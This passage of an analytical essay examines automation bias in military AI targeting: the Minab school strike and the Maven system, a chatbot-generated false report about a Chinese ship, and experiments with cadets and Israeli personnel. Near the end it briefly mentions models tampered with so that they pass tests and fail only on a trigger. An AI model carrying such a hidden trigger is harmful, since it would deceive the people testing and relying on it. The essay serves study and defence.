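Most of what is known about the Pentagon's investigation comes from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN in July and to Bloomberg in September. Many later articles only repeat these two accounts. Bloomberg's sources, some of whom took part in the investigation, described a series of preventable failures. Besides the old data, they blamed an order for an overwhelming attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left less time to finalise the target list. They also blamed excessive reliance on AI and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. US Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. Bloomberg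 says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

The UN mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes.

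The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. But a US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

### Did Maven choose the school?

The officials told Bloomberg that Maven recommended the site, not that Maven discovered it. The site already had its old classification when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Central Command particularly wanted to hit the IRGC's naval division, and the base beside the school was a naval installation, so a high ranking made sense if the classification was correct.

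Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. That figure has little bearing on Minab, because nobody has reported that the software misidentified an image of the school as a barracks. It seems to have ranked an incorrect database record, and officers compiling a list by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake.

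Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both defences may be correct, but they concern whether Maven malfunctioned. People can over-trust a machine that works as designed, as Tesla's Autopilot did in the 2016 crash.

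Bloomberg's sources describe what could be automation bias. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. If they assumed that unflagged records were sound when they could have checked them, they made an omission error. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

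Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags problems, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The function makes the staff's expectation more reasonable than it was in February, but it also gives them a better excuse for not checking the intelligence themselves. The most important measure is therefore how many stale records it misses.

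### Trust or haste

CNN's July report suggests a different explanation. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some records were years out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Antena 3 adds that a target with such a warning could be put on the list only with a senior officer's approval.

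Before the attack, analysts had been rushing to update the records of thousands of targets, starting with mobile targets and the sites that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile positions. Fixed sites came later, and many of their records were more than ten years old when the bombing began. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) names the IRGC facility beside the school as one of these sites.

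According to CNN, the commanders overrode a warning from the system that was correct in the one respect that mattered. If so, they were not trusting the computer too much.

The two accounts may concern different people. A senior officer could have accepted an old record to save time, and the record could then have passed into Maven without its warning. Staff further along the chain would have seen a recommended target without the warning, and might reasonably have assumed that somebody had checked it. This is conjecture, because it is not publicly known whether Maven's users could see the warnings.

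| Who | What they reportedly did | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Recorded the changes in a separate system | A missing link between databases |
| Analysts before the war | Updated the most dangerous targets first | Setting priorities under a deadline |
| Senior commanders | Approved old records despite warnings | Accepting a known risk |
| Some Central Command staff | Expected Maven to flag stale data | Possibly automation bias |

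As in Gaza, the attacking side set its own deadline. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or just over one working day for 20 analysts. A proper review takes longer, and the analysts had more than 1,000 records to check. But the side that strikes first can usually delay the attack by a day or a week, or leave a doubtful site off the first day's list.

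### The report about a Chinese ship

The second incident, during the same war, involved an intelligence report unrelated to choosing targets in Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes how the report circulated across the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

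An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to produce the intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's story, the analyst entered intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

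Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to two of them, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found the error. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

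CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its story relies on unnamed sources, and the military has neither confirmed nor contradicted their account. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN's questions.

The analyst is a better candidate for automation bias than anyone in the Minab case, because the analyst followed a chatbot that was wrong when intelligence about the manifest was available. That intelligence was usable contrary evidence if it named an ordinary industrial product that a quick search would have explained. But if it gave a technical name for something with both civilian and nuclear uses, perhaps only a specialist would have seen the mistake.

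The officers who prepared the boarding had less chance to be sceptical, because what they received looked like ordinary intelligence. A chatbot's answer pasted into an e-mail would have raised questions, but a report in the usual format made it look as if a trained person had weighed the evidence. The officers were in much the same position as Israeli commanders who did not know whether a recommended target came from an algorithm. The second use of AI may therefore have done more harm than its modest purpose suggests.

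People caught this error in time, but it is unclear why they rechecked the intelligence. If officers always do so before boarding a foreign ship, the safeguard worked as intended, though very late. But if someone only happened to have a doubt that day, a similar error could be missed next time. It is also not known how many other AI-assisted reports the military acted on that spring, or how many of them were right.

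### The triage trap

Six weeks before the war, *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) described another way AI can mislead a commander. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that AI systems increasingly determine which options a commander sees at all. He calls this the triage trap and says it is not automation bias. Under automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system shows the commander only the target it ranks "best".

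Suppose software rates a building as 55% likely to be a barracks and 45% likely to be a school. An officer who sees both figures and approves the strike because "barracks" came first has given that option too much weight, and training in scepticism might have helped. If the screen shows only "barracks", the officer has no alternative to weigh, and scepticism alone won't reveal the 45% likelihood that the building is a school.

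Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a particular man, who left by a side door with his head lowered and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted feeds with more confident matches. An analyst missed him until another sensor suggested that he had left, then rewound the video and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof, of how an AI system's ranking can keep evidence from the person who needs it.

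Because of this distinction, he argues that military doctrine should specify when a system must present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also proposes that analysts record a judgment before they see the system's confidence score, and that officers explain in one sentence why a target qualifies. He accepts that steps like these cannot fully make up for options the system never displayed.

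The distinction helps explain some cases in which nobody had usable evidence against the machine, but Talbert does not apply it very well to the Patriot shootdowns. He treats them as automation bias because, he argues, crews trusted the system over visible human observations that contradicted it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any such evidence within reach, so they were closer to lacking an alternative than to ignoring one.

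Talbert concedes that the failure is old and that AI accelerates it. Staff officers have long filtered what commanders see, but a commander can ask an officer what he left out and why. Software may be unable to provide that information unless someone designed it to keep a record.

In the Minab case, the possibility that the site had become a school never reached the main database because two systems were not connected, so it could not appear among the options. No AI had ranked the information too low. The commanders who overrode the warnings were not in the triage trap either, since they could see that a record needed review. The ship case fits the triage trap better, because the finished report that reached the people planning to board no longer included any other reading of the cargo.

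### What a human decision guarantees

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* also quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing reported about Minab contradicts him, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but he cited no findings from the investigation.

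Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Cooper and the witnesses can both be right, because he described who makes the final decision and they questioned how meaningful that decision is. An officer who has an hour to approve 50 targets has 72 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a label and a recommendation but not to find out whether a compound has changed since 2013. The officer still makes the final decision, as Cooper described, but has little control over whether it is correct.

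People had the final say about both the school and the ship. The important difference seems to be that somebody checked the evidence behind the report before the boarding, whereas those reviewing the Minab target either did not check the underlying record or accepted that it was old. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

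Summers thinks the present form of human oversight cannot continue at the speed AI makes possible. He wants allied governments to redesign it and, before they fully integrate the technology, to agree which judgments should stay with people. His proposal is more useful than repeating that a human decides, because it requires governments to specify those judgments and give someone time to make them.

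### No public record of how people used the AI

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and if so, whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has still not answered publicly. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg partly answered the question, but they spoke anonymously and said they could not share everything.

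Investigators could not answer the lawmakers' question from a signature on a strike order alone. The officer who signed might have trusted Maven's recommendation, seen the warning and taken the risk, seen no warning on the screen, or doubted the target but obeyed the deadline. Only the first of these might be automation bias. To tell them apart, investigators need the same kinds of records as in the Gaza case, especially records of what Maven displayed for the Minab site and whether the warning about its age was still attached. For the ship, they would need the analyst's questions to the chatbot and its replies.

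They also need figures for the other targets. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 targets carry a warning, and the only wrong targets are four of those 200. The whole list is then 99.6% accurate, but a commander who approves a target with a warning runs a 2% risk of error, so the overall accuracy may not justify approving the list quickly. Approving such targets was a policy if the real commanders knew of a risk like this, and automation bias if they believed that Maven had removed it.

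It is also unclear how much of this information anyone recorded. Parts of the US government use different AI systems under different rules, and officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking what the systems produce. The report about the ship was apparently not labelled as partly written by AI when officers received it. The Pentagon can later release any records that are secret, but if nobody kept them, even its own investigators have to rely on people's memories of how much they trusted the AI, and the experiments with pilots suggest that such memories are unreliable.

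Officials say the Minab investigation has been nearly complete for months. But advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth have told some Pentagon staff that the report will appear after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline may not force an early release, since the Pentagon maintains the investigation is still going on.

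## Experiments with the public, cadets and soldiers

Nobody outside the armed forces can check what officers in Gaza or Iran saw on their screens. In an experiment, researchers decide which advice will be wrong, know what evidence each participant had, and can give other people the same task with different advice. Several teams have run such experiments on military decisions. Their results are more reassuring than the cases, because cadets and soldiers followed machines less readily than many critics expected. But most participants answered surveys about imaginary situations, and the best-known figure for "aversion" to AI seems to include people who agreed with the AI.

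### Nine thousand people and a set of aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults from the general public. It included 1,000 people each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

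Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They began with five practice rounds with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. The first five were easier, and in the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

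After each answer, the participant usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. The advice was no more accurate when the survey described the adviser as well tested.

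The public found the task difficult, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing. After receiving advice, they switched their answers in 23% of rounds. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on an AI's advice, while those who had got every round right did so 18% of the time. This is sensible, since people who have just failed five times have good reason to take advice.

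Participants switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. People seem to tolerate inexperience more easily in a machine than in a person.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and with applications that use AI. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

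The results seemed to fit. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answers on an AI's advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

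The numbers support only part of this. The advice was right half the time, so people who switched more often may have corrected more mistakes as well as made more. The best-informed people also switched less than the complete novices, so if a low switching rate were a sign of aversion, the experts would be the averse ones. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the novices' 20% switching rate as aversion and the experts' 16% as appropriate reliance because their theory predicts it, but the switching rates alone can't confirm that interpretation.

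A figure in their appendix is better evidence because it takes account of whether each switch was right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little AI background corrected a mistake in about half of the switches they made on an algorithm's advice. The other half spoiled a correct answer, so switching left them about where they started. Those with the most AI background corrected a mistake in nearly 70% of such switches and spoiled a correct answer in the rest.

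There is also little data at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three quarters had a background score below about 0.31. The 16% is what the published coefficients predict for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. For the highest score in the sample, 0.86, they predict about 19%, almost the same as for the novices. So there is good evidence that a little knowledge of AI goes with more switching, but much weaker evidence that a lot of knowledge reverses that pattern.

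### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

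The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the machine's advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, participants might have had no way to tell that the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
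| As a share of all those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows measure the same errors in different ways. The 3.9% is 20 divided by 516, which includes the rounds where the AI was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The 8.3% counts only rounds where the AI was wrong. These made up about half of the total, so the rate roughly doubles. (The second pair of figures comes from a statistical model that also allows for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and AI background. Simple division gives nearly the same result, 20 out of about 258 for the cadets and 143 out of about 796 for the civilians.)

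On either measure, the cadets made less than half as many errors as the civilians. But an army that wants to know how often its officers will fail to stop a wrong recommendation needs the second figure, which suggests that cadets follow about one in 12. The first figure could be misread as meaning that they follow only one in 26.

Twenty errors is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the difference between the cadets' and civilians' rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, and they don't overlap.

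Even the 8.3% figure understates how hard it was to resist the machine. Wrong advice could mislead only someone whose first answer was right, because anyone already wrong had no reason to switch. If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 199 of their 258 wrong recommendations contradicted a right answer, and they gave in to 10% of those. By the same calculation, civilians gave in to 35% of 414 such recommendations. These are rough estimates, since the time limit probably made both groups less accurate, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage was at least as large as the published rates indicate.

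### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about military technology, decision-making and AI probably helped, although they say they cannot prove it. There are other explanations, and I think the cadets' skill at the task is the most likely.

The civilians were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, and being told that an algorithm has been extensively tested is a reason to take it. Automation bias also requires contrary evidence that the person can use. The distinguishing features were visible, but people who could not match them to the guide during practice, with feedback and unlimited time, could hardly be expected to do so in ten seconds. Some of the civilians' 143 errors therefore look more like reasonable reliance on the algorithm than automation bias.

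This explanation could still be right even though practice scores had no significant effect, in the statistical model, on how often people followed wrong advice. Skill affects that rate in two opposite ways. Skilled people are harder to mislead, but their first answers are also right more often, so they have more right answers to give up. Suppose one person's first answer is right half the time and they give in to 30% of the wrong advice that contradicts it. They will follow 15% of all the wrong advice they receive. Someone who is right 75% of the time and gives in to 20% will also follow 15%, so the model would show no difference between them even though the second person is the better judge.

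The civilians may also have made less effort. Their rate of switching barely depended on how the survey described the adviser. It was 11.7% when the adviser was well tested and 11.4% when it was not, which is what we would expect if many of them weren't reading the descriptions. The cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, without explaining why, so the ratios are safer to use than the levels.)

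Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to the descriptions as a sign of calibrated trust. The response was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but it could not make their answers more accurate, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one. In an army, trusting such descriptions helps only as far as they are accurate, and an officer who trusts whatever his superiors call thoroughly tested would have trusted Patriot in 2003.

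The three years between the surveys also matter, because chatbots came into wide use during that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft pictures are the same whatever the year, and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. But they also say that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. That exposure could have made any young adult more careful about a machine's advice. Testing civilian students in 2025 would have shown whether it did.

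In the statistical model, neither AI background nor trust in AI had a detectable effect on the cadets' errors, so there is no evidence here that knowing more about AI protected them. This doesn't refute the Dunning-Kruger pattern, because a test for a straight-line relationship can miss a curve that rises and then falls.

The curve is not much help to the training explanation, though. The cadets' average score for AI background was 0.41 and the civilians' was 0.25. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets start further along the curve, where people become better calibrated. This fits the simple averages from 2022, in which switching fell once the score passed about 0.31. But the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to the same data, after allowing for age, education and other differences, peaks at about 0.42, so it would put the cadets almost exactly where people switch most. (The comparison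 is approximate because the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently.)

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some cadets extra practice at recognising aircraft and others extra lessons about AI, then comparing the two groups. Until someone does, the experiment is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less than these civilians did, but it only weakly supports any explanation of why.

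### What the aircraft task leaves out

The experiment tested only commission errors. Participants always received either a recommendation or a message that none was available, and they could not change their answer after that message. So they had no opportunity to miss something because the machine had not flagged it, as happened in the Tesla crashes and perhaps at Minab.

The experiment could not detect the weak form of automation bias, in which a person accepts the machine's answer without looking at the evidence, because each participant studied the aircraft and gave an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst who opens a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first and may never look at the evidence.

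People also tend to be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. This probably made participants follow fewer wrong recommendations and reject more right ones. An army could use that reluctance as a safeguard by having analysts give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, but the rates from this experiment would be too optimistic for an army that doesn't.

### The aversion rate

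People seemed much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the rate of rejecting good advice ("algorithm aversion") was 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, while the rate of following bad advice (automation bias) was 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians. They conclude that whatever makes cadets resist wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept right advice.

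These rates are too high to be real aversion. The 44.4% is 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds. Since the AI was right in only about 258 of the 516, the cadets would have rejected its correct advice 89% of the time. A cadet could reject correct advice only after first giving a different answer, which would have been wrong. So cadets who had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly would have had to answer wrongly at first in at least 89% of the rounds where the AI was right.

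The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues coded people as following the advice only if they switched their answers. A cadet who called an aircraft friendly, and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one, would then have counted as averse to the algorithm.

The table compares the published counts with the number of wrong first answers we would expect if people were as accurate as in practice.

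| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the AI was right (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Expected wrong first answers in those rounds | 59 | 382 |
| Rounds counted as "aversion" | 229 | 718 |
| Implied switches to the right answer | 29 | 78 |

On these assumptions, the cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them about 30 times (59 minus 29). If the time limit had cut their accuracy to 65%, the figure would be about 61. Both figures exceed the 20 times they followed wrong advice, so rejection may well have been more common than automation bias among cadets. But the published counts make it 11 times as common, and the corrected ratio would be about 1.5 or three.

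The two groups probably did not accept helpful corrections at similar rates. If the AI could correct about 59 of the cadets' mistakes, and the cadets accepted 29 of those corrections, they accepted about half. Civilians would have accepted 78 of about 382, or one in five. Cadets might then have been better than civilians both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice, which would make the results more favourable to West Point than Kahn and colleagues claim. But this depends heavily on how accurate people's first answers were, which would be easy to check in the original data.

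The remaining rejections were also probably not a reaction to algorithms in particular. Cadets switched answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that was not significant. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. Someone who ignores all advice equally, whether from stubbornness or confidence, would not switch answers if a person replaced the algorithm.

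### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting tool

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that compared a machine's advice with a person's. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then tested how it affected decisions about strikes. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", particularly when a strike was likely to harm many civilians.

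Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). He reports that he, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found participants more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when expected civilian harm was high, and they found no evidence of automation bias. They had set out to learn whether personnel would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or less because of its limits and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its mistakes, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

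This is stronger evidence of wariness towards machines than the West Point study offers, because the researchers compared the same kind of decision with a human and a machine source. However, neither Shereshevsky's essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap in approval rates, which determines how much it matters in practice. If soldiers approved 60% of strikes recommended by people and 58% of those recommended by software, the difference could be real but have almost no practical effect. If the figures were 60% and 40%, soldiers would be rejecting a third of the strikes they would have approved on a person's recommendation.

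A gap of either size shows only that participants trusted the software less than they trusted the intelligence officers, not that they trusted it too little. Suppose the evidence justified half of a set of strikes, and soldiers approved 80% of the set when officers recommended the strikes and 65% when the software did. The comparison alone would suggest algorithm aversion, but by the definition used so far, the soldiers would be over-relying on both sources because they approved more strikes than the evidence justified.

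To identify real aversion, researchers would need to know which strikes the participants should have approved. The aircraft task had a right answer in every round, but a strike that might kill 15 civilians is hard to score because reasonable officers disagree about whether the military gain justifies the risk. Some of the extra caution about such strikes may therefore be good judgment. A soldier may reasonably think that a decision to risk many lives should not depend on a source nobody can question, even if the software is slightly more accurate.

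The finding still matters for the debate about Gaza. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume, without evidence or any mention of the research on aversion, that people will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations. If Israeli personnel who are free to decide are less willing to strike when a machine recommends it, personal faith in software becomes a less likely explanation for the 20-second approvals that officers described, and orders and pressure from superiors become a more likely one.

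The aversion can protect people only if the decision-maker knows a machine was involved. Senior Israeli commanders and the American officers preparing to board the Chinese ship reportedly did not know this.

Aversion also does little to reduce the number of attacks if the software proposes far more targets than people do. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 60% of the human-led process's targets and only 30% of the AI system's, the human-led process would lead to 60 strikes a year and the AI system to 5,475. He considers this the more serious danger, but says this part of his argument rests on theory rather than experiments.

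### What explanations changed

*Black Box Warfare* also tested "explainable AI", which gives the user some of the reasons behind a recommendation. It reports that this reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, saying that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between strikes recommended by software and by people. Both claims can be true if the remaining gap was too small for the experiment to detect, but it is safer to say that the gap was reduced.

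Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract on his security blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), where a reader who had looked at the full paper added details. According to this reader, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three points of source data to each strike scenario. Participants were also more likely to approve strikes if they felt vengeful towards the enemy, were male or held conservative political views. If those details are right, the effect of explanations may have been measured by comparing two separate experiments. Differences between the two groups of participants could then account for part of the effect, unless the researchers also randomly assigned who saw the explanations.

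A plausible reason for the effect is that people use the source as a substitute for evidence. A soldier who sees only that "the system" has recommended a building will decide based on what he thinks of the system. If he can see an intercepted call, a photograph and a record of visitors, he can judge those, and who collected them matters less.

It is harder to say whether the explanations improved decisions. When aversion to AI falls, soldiers approve more of the strikes AI recommends, or fewer of those people recommend. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are sound. Soldiers who see no explanation approve 50 of them more or less at random, so they approve 40 sound strikes and ten bad ones. With explanations they approve 60, but that number doesn't show how many of the 60 are sound. If the explanations helped them recognise bad recommendations, perhaps 58 are sound. If the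 explanations only made the software more persuasive, 48 are sound and 12 are bad, which is two more bad strikes than without explanations.

An explanation can also be wrong in the same way as the recommendation if both come from the same phone records. To find out whether explanations prevent automation bias, researchers would need to include recommendations they know are wrong and compare how often people reject them with and without an explanation.

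### Attitudes and behaviour

Most other research on military personnel has measured their opinions of AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. He wanted to know what shapes officers' trust in AI that helps with strategic decisions, far above the choice of a single target (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He used a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher randomly varies several features of an imaginary system at once to estimate how much each one matters to people. For example, an officer might prefer a system with closer human supervision even if it is slower.

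These officers are more senior than cadets, so the study complements the West Point one. Kahn and colleagues summarise it together with an earlier survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and say that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This fits the opinions of the cadets in 2025, who were both more excited about AI than the civilians and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the civilians agreed.

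Opinions like these are weak evidence of what people will do. Pilots who shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false alarm wrote afterwards that such an alarm was not enough to act on. An officer may sincerely tell a researcher that humans must supervise AI closely and still approve the fortieth target of the morning without opening its file.

Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations that required moral decisions about lethal force and monitored their choices, instead of relying on surveys alone. Most researchers, they say, assume that people who work with an AI tool will always give its data some consideration, but their findings suggest this isn't necessarily so. People who ignore a tool completely are not a useful safeguard against its mistakes, because they would also ignore it when it was right. They may have been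 too absorbed in the situation to look at the tool, rather than averse to it, but in the data they would be hard to tell from people who had considered its advice and rejected it.

### What a survey can show about war

These experiments randomly assign people to see the same strike with different sources, so a difference in their answers is good evidence that the source affected them, even if the strike is imaginary. But researchers can't assume that the effect would be the same size, or even in the same direction, among officers who have used a system for months.

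Experience is probably the most important difference. Users of a consistently accurate aid gradually stop checking it, as one of the officers who worked with Lavender said he had. A cadet who gets ten recommendations in 12 minutes, with no feedback on whether they were right, cannot form that habit. So people may well be averse to a machine on the first day and trust it too much by the hundredth. For example, a hypothetical officer who rejected three of his first ten recommendations, but only six of the next 300, would seem averse if surveyed at the start, even though wartime records would later show him rejecting very few.

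Time pressure is another difference. Participants in the aircraft task had seven or ten seconds to judge a single picture and nothing else to do, whereas Captain Rogers of the Vincennes was judging an aircraft while his ship was fighting gunboats. Stress could increase reliance on a machine by leaving no time to check it, or reduce that reliance by making people fall back on their own expectations. We can't tell which from these surveys.

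Participants also face no consequences for refusing a recommendation, whereas officers in Gaza said their superiors shouted at them for more targets. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel had behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. That worry is reasonable, especially after so much publicity about Lavender, because soldiers might want to show that they don't obey machines blindly. Most of the 2,015 participants had probably never approved an air strike, as the Israeli centre that produced targets had only about 300 soldiers.

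Some of these gaps are easy to close. Researchers could have officers spend several weeks using a replica whose advice is right 98% of the time, with a few errors that a careful check would reveal. They could also give only some of the officers a quota. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams working under standing procedures that call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not to automation bias in the person at the screen.

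## Training, interface design and rules against automation bias

Armed forces have to choose safeguards against automation bias before researchers have run most of these experiments. Several measures have worked on civilians, particularly those that make people look at the evidence before they accept a machine's answer. Most of these measures take time, but none of the main official rules sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

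### Practising with a system that fails

Instructors can keep trainees in the habit of checking a reliable machine by making the training version fail occasionally, so that their checks sometimes find a real error.

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues instead taught people about automation bias and the errors it causes. This training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

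A likely reason for the difference is that seeing a recommendation reminds trained people to check it, but they get no such reminder when an alert is missing. If so, such training might help a pilot following a faulty flight director more than an officer who assumes that Maven would have flagged an old record.

The practice failures also need to be realistic. Kahn and colleagues point out in *What is Human in Judgment* that AI errors now tend to be plausible but false, rather than obvious. Trainees who have only seen a hospital labelled as a tank will learn to catch absurd mistakes, but may still miss that a building labelled as a barracks has become a school. Instructors can't rehearse some failures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software, describe models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests and fail only when a particular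 trigger appears.

Besides the simulator time it takes, the main drawback of this training is that it may produce algorithm aversion. If the aid fails in half of the exercises but in only 2% of real cases, trainees may later reject a lot of good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the real failure rate and marking them down for rejecting correct advice as well as for following wrong advice.

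### Deciding before seeing the advice

An analyst who has to record a judgment before seeing the machine's answer must at least look at the evidence, and the answer can't influence that judgment. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for an AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make a meal healthier. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that lets its analysts choose their own interface may get one that reduces over-reliance less.

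The West Point experiment can't tell us how well this measure works on cadets, because none of them saw the advice first.

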